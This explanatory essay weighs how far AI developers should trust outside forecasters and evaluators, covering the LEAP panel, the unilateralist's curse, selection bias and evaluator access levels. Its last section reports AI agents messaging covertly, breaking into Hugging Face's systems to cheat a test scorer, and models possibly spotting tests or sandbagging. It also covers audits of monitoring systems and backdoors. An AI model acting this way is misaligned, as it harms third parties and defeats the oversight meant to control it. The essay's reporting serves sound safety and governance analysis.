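# How much weight AI developers should give to outside forecasters and researchers

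## Who the outsiders are and what giving them weight means

Only a few companies can train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Before such a company trains or releases a new model, it has to judge how dangerous the model might be. Insiders, the people who work for or lead these companies, make that judgment with direct access to the model. Outsiders are the professors, forecasting panels, government institutes and testing organizations that estimate the same dangers but cannot build or release a frontier model themselves. Their estimates often differ from the company's.

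Suppose a company is about to release a model that it expects to speed up AI progress considerably. Its leaders put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1 percent, defining a catastrophe as an event caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Then they look at an outside panel's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about nearly the same event (more than 10 percent of people dead within five years). The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 10 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. For 2050, the figures were 5 percent and 1 percent.

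The company's 1 percent and the panel's 10 percent are both estimates of the risk from AI as a whole, but the company has to decide about the risk that this one release adds. Somebody who believes the higher number will probably also think the release is riskier, so the company has to account for the gap. It can point out that the panel has never seen the model, and the panel can answer that the company has a product to sell. How much should the outside estimate count, given that outsiders know less but may also have less reason to want a reassuring answer?

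### Four kinds of outsider

Academics mostly produce papers, surveys of expert opinion and advice to governments. A current example is MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic steps against these risks, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5 percent for each of the 24. The list includes environmental harm and inequality, and the survey defines "catastrophic" differently from the panel, so the company in the example should not compare this 5 percent with the panel's 10 percent. Universities, public funders and foundations pay for most academic work of this kind, and AI companies pay for some of it. Academics can largely see only what companies publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's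 governor requested, describes the industry as systemically opaque in key areas, including data acquisition, safety practices and testing before release.

Government safety institutes are publicly funded bodies that study and test advanced AI. They produce test results, guidance and research agendas, such as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed an international meeting in May 2026 and is meant to attract public and private funding for safety research. The people it lists come from universities, Japan's AI Safety Institute and Huawei, so insiders can contribute to a government document. An institute's access (what a company lets it see or test) depends on agreements with developers or on the law. With a good agreement, it may test a model months before any university researcher can.

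Independent evaluators test particular models. METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80 percent success rate on software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This measures ability, and somebody still has to work out what it implies for risk. Donors fund some evaluators and developers pay others, which gives the second group a financial reason to please the developers. Evaluators usually see more of a model than academics do, but the developer decides how much, unless it agrees to an embedded assessment with access like an employee's. Partly for this reason, Bommasani and colleagues favor safe harbors, which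 are legal protections for outside testers.

Forecasters produce probabilities, mainly from public information, and philanthropy funds much of their work. The panel in the opening example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), produces the forecasts that developers are most likely to see.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, started LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys:

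| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| AI industry | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |
| AI policy specialists | 119 |

The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Most of them earned the label by finishing in the top 2 percent of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The last group is 1,400 members of the American public, mostly people who had put a lot of effort into earlier studies. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population.

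The grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the donor Craig Falls supported the research. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, lists $1,071,000 over two years under potential risks from advanced AI. A developer could fairly ask whether the panel's answers lean toward alarm, though the funding does not show that they do.

LEAP's panel includes some insiders. Twenty of its industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Another 21 work for other leading AI companies or helped to build a leading language model, so insiders make up between 6 and 12 percent of the experts. They were also harder to recruit. Staff of top AI labs, defined somewhat differently, made up 18 percent of the people invited but 8 percent of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern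 about AI risk is common, went from 14 percent of invitees to 28 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both and found that their main results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because the check covered the first three surveys, which came before the catastrophe questions, and reweighting cannot correct for any difference in views between the lab employees who agreed to take part and those who declined.

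Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy under a scoring rule that makes honest answers the best strategy. The prizes work for questions that resolve within a few years, but not for those that resolve in 2100. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected to how the report worded the results of a question on slow, moderate and rapid progress. Forecasters had predicted what share of panelists would later choose each scenario, but the report presented their answers as the probability of the scenario itself. The institute corrected the text.

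### The unilateralist's curse

One argument for consulting others applies even if the company means well, has thought hard about the risk and has better information than any panel. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N actors who can each carry out the same initiative alone and want to do so only if it is good for everyone. None of them knows the initiative's true value, V*. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

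When V* is negative, going ahead is a mistake, and an actor makes it whenever the error is larger than −V*. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

Nothing happens only if all N actors hold back, so with independent errors the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Take V* = −1 and normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An actor now goes wrong only by being more than one standard deviation too optimistic, which has a probability of about 16 percent. With one actor, that is the whole risk. With five, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841 to the fifth power, or 0.42, and so the chance that somebody goes ahead is 58 percent. (Four actors give 49.9 percent, a shade under the half that Bostrom and colleagues report.)

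Nobody in this model is selfish, and everyone's estimates are unbiased. The harm arises because whoever makes the most optimistic of the five estimates decides what happens to everyone. The name plays on the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

A developer's readiness to release is a reason for it to doubt its own estimate, particularly if other companies could have released something similar and chose not to. One remedy is to require a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where V* is a random draw with mean zero and the same spread as the errors, the best threshold rises from zero for a lone actor to 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The other remedy is to ask other people for their estimates. If the five actors in the worked case share their estimates and act on the average, their errors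 largely cancel, and the chance of a wrong go-ahead falls from 58 percent to a little over 1 percent.

How well this applies to AI companies depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading safety test, they behave more like one actor, which weakens the curse but also makes averaging their estimates nearly useless. The curse is also milder for actions that can be undone, such as releasing a model that the company can still withdraw. Outsiders are not among the N, since they cannot release anything. Their estimates can still serve as extra readings of V*, though there is disagreement over whether to count people who could not act.

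### Belief weight and decision weight

"Giving weight" to outsiders can mean two things. Belief weight is how much an outside estimate changes the developer's own probability estimate. Decision weight is how much outside judgment constrains what the developer does, regardless of what the developer believes.

Outsiders can influence a company's beliefs and its decisions separately. The company at 1 percent might have a policy of holding back a release if it thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5 percent. If it gives the panel's 10 percent a belief weight of one fifth, its new estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 percent. That is nearly triple its original estimate, but the release still goes ahead as planned. A second company, also at 1 percent, thinks the panel is wrong and keeps its estimate unchanged. It still holds back its release, because it has promised not to release while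 the panel's median is above 5 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the second company's attitude with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", and in their model it works about as well as changing one's mind. If the five actors keep their own estimates but agree to abide by a majority vote, a wrong go-ahead requires three of them to be mistaken, which happens about 3 percent of the time.

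Belief weight makes sense only to the extent that outsiders' estimates contain information the company lacks. A company could grant decision weight for other reasons, such as doubt about its own judgment when a competitor is about to launch.

### Choosing which outsiders to believe

Outsiders also disagree with each other, sometimes widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried domain experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. A skeptical group made up mainly of superforecasters put it at 0.12 percent. Existential catastrophe means extinction or a collapse without recovery, so these figures are not comparable with LEAP's. But they show that a developer who wants to listen to outsiders has to decide which of them to give more weight.

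The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) is the standard treatment of this kind of choice. It lists five sources of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's guide for policy makers, *Expertise and public policy*, presents almost the same five as questions.

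AI developers are not laypeople. Goldman treats one expert judging another as a separate case, because experts can check each other's claims against their own beliefs. This makes the arguments much easier to assess. But *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), a set of experiments on how people weigh advisers when they get no feedback, points out that people who trust advisers for agreeing with them will overrate those who share their biases. Developers get no feedback on forecasts of catastrophe either, so a company that grades outsiders by how close they come to its own estimate will end up favoring those who make the same mistakes it does.

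Goldman argues that the number of experts who agree proves little by itself. A second expert's agreement with the first adds evidence only if the second was more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's followers would agree either way, so their agreement adds nothing. LEAP's members are not followers of anyone, but many of them have read the same company announcements and benchmark results, so 339 of them provide less evidence than 339 independent experts would. Third-party appraisal has a similar limit. The superforecaster label is hard to earn, but it mostly certifies skill at short-range geopolitical questions.

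Outsiders would seem to do best on the criterion of interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some of that gap may reflect which drugs the companies chose to test. Goldman also warns that researchers across a whole field can overstate their findings to win funding. People who study AI risk for a living could do the same.

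He thinks the track record may be the best evidence of all. Track records are useful because claims that only a specialist can judge today can often be checked by anyone later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Forecasts of benchmark scores or AI investment can be checked within a year or two. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked in time for the release it was supposed to inform, so a developer has to guess from people's short-range accuracy how good their long-range judgment is. Murphy and colleagues plan to study how the two are related as LEAP's questions resolve.

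## Whether people who cannot build the technology should be counted

Bostrom and colleagues propose a majority vote as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but only actors who could carry out the initiative themselves may vote. If these actors cannot communicate, each should imagine the same vote and go ahead only if it would probably pass. An AI company that followed either rule would consider the views of its closest competitors but ignore those of professors, forecasters and government testers.

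Bostrom and colleagues then question their own restriction of the vote to people who can act. People who cannot act may still be competent to judge. Many of them will also have to live with the result, and it seems wrong for two out of three capable actors to impose something on millions of people who almost all think it harmful. There may also be people who could have developed the capability but didn't because they thought the project was a bad idea, and leaving them out biases the vote toward the project.

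There are also arguments for counting only those who can build the technology. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open, but the one advantage they grant this narrower vote is that capable actors are usually easy to identify. Building a technology may also teach people things about its dangers that they could not learn otherwise. Another argument concerns what voters give up. In one example, five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project that affects the whole world. Four agree to be bound by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The others could reasonably exclude it because it is giving nothing up. Outsiders do not give up any plans of their own when an AI company holds back, so a company might want to exclude them for the same reason.

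Outsiders are not very hard to identify in AI. Those described so far publish their estimates under their own names or their organization's, while a competitor may not disclose its view of its own unreleased model. The other arguments need more attention.

### Competence, exposure and sacrifice

A test of competence would not cleanly separate insiders from outsiders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It warns that they are experts in AI research rather than in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops. Generalists may know more about those factors and less about AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's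 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This result gives a company no reason to exclude either group as incompetent, though it does not prove that either can judge the chance of a catastrophe decades away.

If building AI taught people a lot about the overall danger, researchers in industry should give different estimates from researchers at universities. Grace and colleagues asked both groups for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent in each. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, giving a median probability of 12.75 percent to an extremely good long-run outcome, compared with 10 percent in academia. This is a weak test, because "industry"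 includes many people who have never worked on a frontier model. People also like round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5 percent and still differ. But there is no sign in the survey that working in industry changes how people see the extinction risk.

The moral argument that affected people deserve a say supports giving them decision weight. Since frontier AI could affect everyone, that weight would go to the general public rather than to professors and forecasters, who are not a representative sample of the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed. A company cannot learn from either figure whether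 people would want it to release a particular model.

Being affected by a risk does not make people good at estimating it. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw examples of the odds of rare events. A company could reasonably accept limits that the public sets through its government while giving the public's probabilities almost no weight in its own estimates of the risk.

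The argument from sacrifice applies less well to outsiders than to the fifth nation. The fifth nation is a problem because it can go ahead alone and refuses to promise that it won't. Excluding it also puts some pressure on it to accept the vote. An outside forecaster cannot go ahead, so there is no promise to ask for. Outsiders also have something at stake. If a delayed model would have led to new medicines, they wait for them like everyone else, and they would be among the possible victims of a catastrophe. Only the company loses revenue, but the vote is about whether the release is good for everyone, and the company's revenue is a small part of that. The argument is stronger against another AI company that intends to release its model regardless of what the others decide.

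Even if it were unfair to let outsiders vote, that would not affect how much weight developers should give their beliefs, because a forecast is equally informative whether or not the forecaster is bound by the result.

### A poll of builders and a poll of abstainers

Selection gives a company a reason to listen to outsiders even if it thinks its own staff are just as competent.

Suppose a project would do moderate harm, so its true value V* is −0.5, and many people consider building it. Their estimates have the same kind of random error as in the model of the curse, with a standard deviation of 1, and they build only if their estimate is positive. This requires an error above 0.5, which happens 31 percent of the time. Errors above that cutoff average φ(0.5)/0.309 = 0.352/0.309 = 1.14, where φ is the standard normal density, so the builders' estimates average −0.5 + 1.14 = +0.64. The other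 69 percent have errors that average −0.352/0.691 = −0.51, so their estimates average −1.01.

| Who answers the poll | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Builders (31 percent of the group) | +0.64 |
| Abstainers (69 percent) | −1.01 |
| Builders and abstainers in equal numbers | −0.18 |
| The whole group | −0.50 |

Everyone in the example is equally competent, and no one is individually prone to overestimate or underestimate. Yet the builders on average think a harmful project is clearly good, because only people with positive estimates became builders. This selection turns random error into bias, so asking more builders would not help, and a vote based on their estimates would be unanimous.

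Abstainers would vote unanimously against the project for the same kind of reason. Here they would be right, though they exaggerate the harm. But if the true value were +0.5 instead of −0.5, 69 percent would build, and the other 31 percent, whose estimates average −0.64, would all vote against a good project. A panel with equal numbers from each side would also be skewed. When the true value is −0.5, the panel's average estimate is −0.18, less than half the true harm, because builders have half the seats but are only 31 percent of the group.

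What people learn by building can correct part of the skew. Suppose each builder gets a second reading of the project's value after starting work, as accurate as the first and independent of it. The second readings average −0.5, the true value, because nobody used them to decide whether to build. A builder who gives the two readings equal weight ends up at +0.07 on average, which is much closer to the truth but still positive. Somebody who wants to learn from builders should ask what they have found out since they began, and give less weight to the opinion that led them to start. This works less well if people who find something alarming leave, because those who remain are again a selected group.

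Builders sometimes agree to stop. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. Both the moratorium and the guidelines came from consensus rather than a vote. The example suggests that people who chose a field can change their minds about its dangers when new concerns come up, though it doesn't refute the selection argument.

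The model only partly fits AI companies. Somebody who thinks frontier AI is dangerous may still start a company because they believe others will build it anyway and less carefully, so starting one doesn't always reflect a low estimate of the danger. Very few outsiders are abstainers in the model's sense. For example, a professor without the money or hardware to train a frontier model has not decided against it. The closest match is a researcher who turned down or left a job at an AI company because of the risks. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers as a group may be less worried than they would otherwise be, because people who think a technology will end badly have a reason to work on something else.

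People who never had the choice to build the technology are more useful to ask than either builders or abstainers. In the model, their estimates of V* are right on average because nothing has sorted them by those estimates. They would be the ideal group for a company to ask if their information were as good as the builders' and nothing else had sorted them by how worried they are.

### How outsiders select themselves

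People who study AI risk were often worried about it to begin with. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to spend years studying it, or to answer an invitation to discuss it.

The organizers of the 2022 tournament, for example, approached existential-risk groups, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. The sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, from Phil Tetlock's research team, described the project as being about predictors of existential risk. From hundreds of applicants, the organizers picked the 80 with the most expertise: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.

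According to the organizers' report, about 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44 percent of the experts and 11 percent of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Nobody knows how the dropouts' views would have changed the results, but the experts who stayed may well be the ones who care most about the subject.

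The experts may still have been right. Working on a risk for 200 hours a year suggests knowledge as well as worry, and the organizers wanted people with knowledge. But the number of worried experts on such a panel depends partly on who applied, so a company should not treat it as a count of independent judges who looked at the evidence and became worried.

Superforecasters earned their label in tournaments about geopolitics, where their opinion of AI risk made no difference, so they are closer to the people in the model who had no choice to make. But superforecasters could still choose whether to join, and the form they saw also mentioned existential risk, so some self-selection probably remains. They may also share errors unrelated to how they came to take part.

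For the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, whose peer-reviewed version was published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to every AI researcher they could reach who had published at one of six leading venues in 2022. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress and, after a pilot, offered everyone $50. They got responses from 15 percent of the 18,459 working addresses. To check who was missing, they compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. The team concludes that most groups responded at similar rates. The shortage of industry staff is a significant exception for a company that wants to know whether researchers like its own were properly represented.

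The survey could not compare the opinions of respondents and non-respondents, since people who ignore a survey do not reveal what they think. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10 percent chance on AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If researchers with this view were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be between 23 and 34 percent. That would be a large difference in response rates for an invitation that did not mention risk, yet a substantial minority of the field would still be seriously worried. Only 10 percent of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so activists do not seem to have dominated the survey.

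Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about a subject should improve people's predictions, but that people who are already concerned are also more likely to think about it. Separating these two effects is not possible with a survey taken at a single time, but could be done by following the same researchers from before they took up the subject.

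AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a later survey round, covering 2024, that again drew on people who publish at top AI venues. Recruiting this way selects for people who chose a career in AI, but not for interest in risk.

A Harvard audience shows how much self-selection might skew a group's answers. In March 2026, Soares, who runs a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, gave a talk there about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it began, he and Kestin gave the audience almost the same extinction question that Grace and colleagues had used. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the talk, the median initial answer was 50 percent, ten times the researchers' 5 percent. People who had hardly heard of the arguments were about as worried beforehand as those who knew them well, which suggests that concern had drawn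 them there more than knowledge had. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of self-selection, because the Harvard respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, chose from ranges instead of filling in a blank, and answered more than two years after the researchers did.

Before looking at a panel's estimates, a company can learn a good deal by asking how the panel recruited its members. Sending vague invitations to a whole field, or selecting people for their accuracy in other subjects, is better than an open call to people interested in catastrophe. The company should apply the same standard to its own staff, who chose to work there.

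Self-selection also causes problems for the imagined vote. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that tournament participants who were strongly concerned about AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, in a project that included four months of discussion. A company's leaders, who mostly talk to each other, could easily make the opposite mistake and assume that outsiders are about as relaxed as they are. Bostrom and colleagues expect the imagined vote to help somewhat even when people overestimate how widely others share their views, but developers don't need to imagine outsiders' estimates when those estimates are public.

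### Lone actors who turned out to be right

An obvious objection to any vote, wide or narrow, is that a lot of progress has come from people who ignored the majority. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It also points out that Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged in a 2013 draft that their principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. On this view, people already face enough pressure to conform, and a further rule against acting alone would mostly hold back useful ideas.

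Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, but they offer two replies. First, people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, such as that of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and started a plague. Second, even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, that may be because other forces, such as deference to authority, were making people too cautious, and the curse pushed them closer to the right level of boldness. Where originality brings prizes and money, as it does in science today, the curse can make people too bold.

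The second reply seems right for AI, where investors and competitors reward speed. Semmelweis and Tubman also were not releasing a technology that might be impossible to recall. A commenter on the post proposed the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would have let Galileo keep his theory. A company can follow this rule by estimating a model's danger before it looks at anyone else's estimate, and then giving weight to other people's estimates when it decides whether to release the model.

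Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions usually keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because the later stages of drug development are there to catch them. Entrepreneurs can likewise pursue ideas that most people think worthless, since a market economy needs some of them to try. The curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in under-regulated areas and with new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would belong to all three categories.

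Armstrong's example of an extreme risk is research that gives flu viruses new abilities. When critics challenged this research, the scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. A vote among builders would be roughly equivalent. Armstrong adds that there is little data on extreme disasters, so estimates depend heavily on each person's model of the problem and vary widely. Wider disagreement also makes the selection effect worse. If the standard deviation in the worked example is 2 instead of 1, the builders' average estimate rises from +0.64 to +1.43, although the project is as harmful as before.

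Daniel Ellsberg's case shows how much can depend on who votes. Ellsberg had clearance to read the Pentagon Papers and leaked them to the press. These secret documents revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If he had imagined a vote among the people able to leak the papers, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote including outsiders might have gone the other way.

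That may be so, but the outsiders could not have known what was in the papers until somebody leaked them. An AI company has a similar problem when it wants outside opinions on test results it considers too dangerous to publish. It can show them to a few people in confidence, but it has to choose those people.

The reply also lets the person who wants to act choose whose views to count. Anyone who loses a vote among colleagues can look for a larger group that would have voted differently, and a company that dislikes one panel's forecast can usually find another panel with a lower one. To prevent this, the company would have to name the outsiders it will listen to before it knows their estimates.

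## What outsiders cannot see, and for which questions it matters

A company that names its outside advisers in advance still has to decide what to show them. Most outside estimates of AI risk come from people who have seen only what the companies publish. How much this weakens an estimate depends on what the companies do not publish and on which question the outsiders are answering.

### What insiders learn first

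In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.) The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had found a way to send each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's training runs had been using unauthorized message boards since May. OpenAI described this publicly in August. An outside forecaster who asked in June whether AI agents would start cooperating without permission could not have known that they already had.

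Insiders also have models that outsiders usually cannot use. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

Training methods are harder to see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what evaluators get and found no frontier company that had disclosed more about its training data than broad facts, such as which topics it had left out. Outsiders often get only a summary of internal test results. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own, which is useful but much less informative than the results themselves. A company also knows which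 model it plans to release, when, and with what safeguards, while a panel forecasting next year's capabilities has to guess.

Outsiders cannot easily count loss-of-control incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 and claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, forecasters have probably been working from a small part of the record.

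Insiders can miss things too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) mention in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Anthropic initially failed to notice incidents in which its models got into the systems of three other organizations during its security tests. An employee who works on one safeguard may also know little about the rest of the company.

Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. But companies also withhold information that outsiders need to interpret what the companies do publish. *Frontier AI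 Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely reveals exactly how a company ran a test, whether the result would hold in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate three dimensions of access. Model access is what evaluators can do with the model. Information is what the company tells them about its training data, internal tests, safeguards and how it will run the model. Time is how long they have to evaluate it. They combine these dimensions into three access levels, which they believe match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

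| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: put questions to the model and read its answers, including from versions without safety training | Minimal: for example, the model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also retrain the model on chosen data and see how probable each piece of an answer was | Substantial: also how the company ran its tests and which settings it uses | At least 20 business days |
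| AL3 | White-box: also inspect and change the model's internal states | Comprehensive: also full test reports, the make-up of the training data and rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days |

An AL1 assessor learns much less from finding no dangerous behavior than from finding some. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of every 10,000 answers. An assessor who reads 1,000 randomly chosen answers has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is 0.905). If the model gives ten million answers after its release, about a thousand will be dangerous. Real assessors do better because they deliberately look for dangerous behavior, but their results then depend on how well they write prompts. AL1 therefore supports only what Charnock and colleagues call basic assurance, mostly about obvious weaknesses.

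With AL2, an assessor can measure how close the model came to giving a dangerous answer that it withheld, and can retrain the model to bring out abilities that safety training may have hidden. The assessor can then say with some confidence how much harm hostile users could do with the model. However, the company only describes its internal tests, so the assessor cannot read the transcripts to check whether the company interpreted them correctly. An assessor at this level would also struggle to tell whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

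AL3 provides the transcripts, and the model's internal states may show whether it is hiding an ability. This should give the most accurate results, but the evidence for this comes from experiments on open models, which anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Even an AL3 assessor has to trust the company somewhat, since the company chooses which documents to hand over. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how little they depend on such trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of their four levels, and they think the top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems.

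More of one kind of access doesn't make up for too little of another. Complete documentation will not help a black-box tester find a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off), and a tester with only a few days will not have time to read all the documentation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the European code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognized that it was being tested. Full transcripts of Anthropic's own tests could have helped to settle whether it had.

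The British institute has had a much closer look at safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it and its American counterpart several versions of the filters that screen their models' inputs and outputs, along with design details and known weaknesses. The same outsider may therefore be well placed to judge a company's filters but poorly placed to judge its newest model. A developer weighing the institute's opinion should ask what access it had for that particular question, rather than rely on its status as a government body.

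### Evaluators inside the companies

The access levels are mainly about models, but the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, before any release. Whether something similar could happen again depends on what permissions a company gives its agents, how it monitors them, and what its staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders need access like an employee's to judge this reliably. Remote testers given a copy of the company's systems would struggle to verify that it was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

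METR carried out the first embedded assessment of this kind in March 2026. One staff member, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and that Anthropic staff answered his questions throughout. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which have since been fixed. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

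METR called one of these flaws highly non-obvious to anybody without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote tester would probably have missed it, and Anthropic's own staff had not found it despite having that knowledge. An outsider with an insider's access can evidently find flaws that staff miss. But one person examined only some of the systems for three weeks, so the exercise offers little reassurance about the rest.

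The second assessment was the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They took no payment from OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had an impossible task. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

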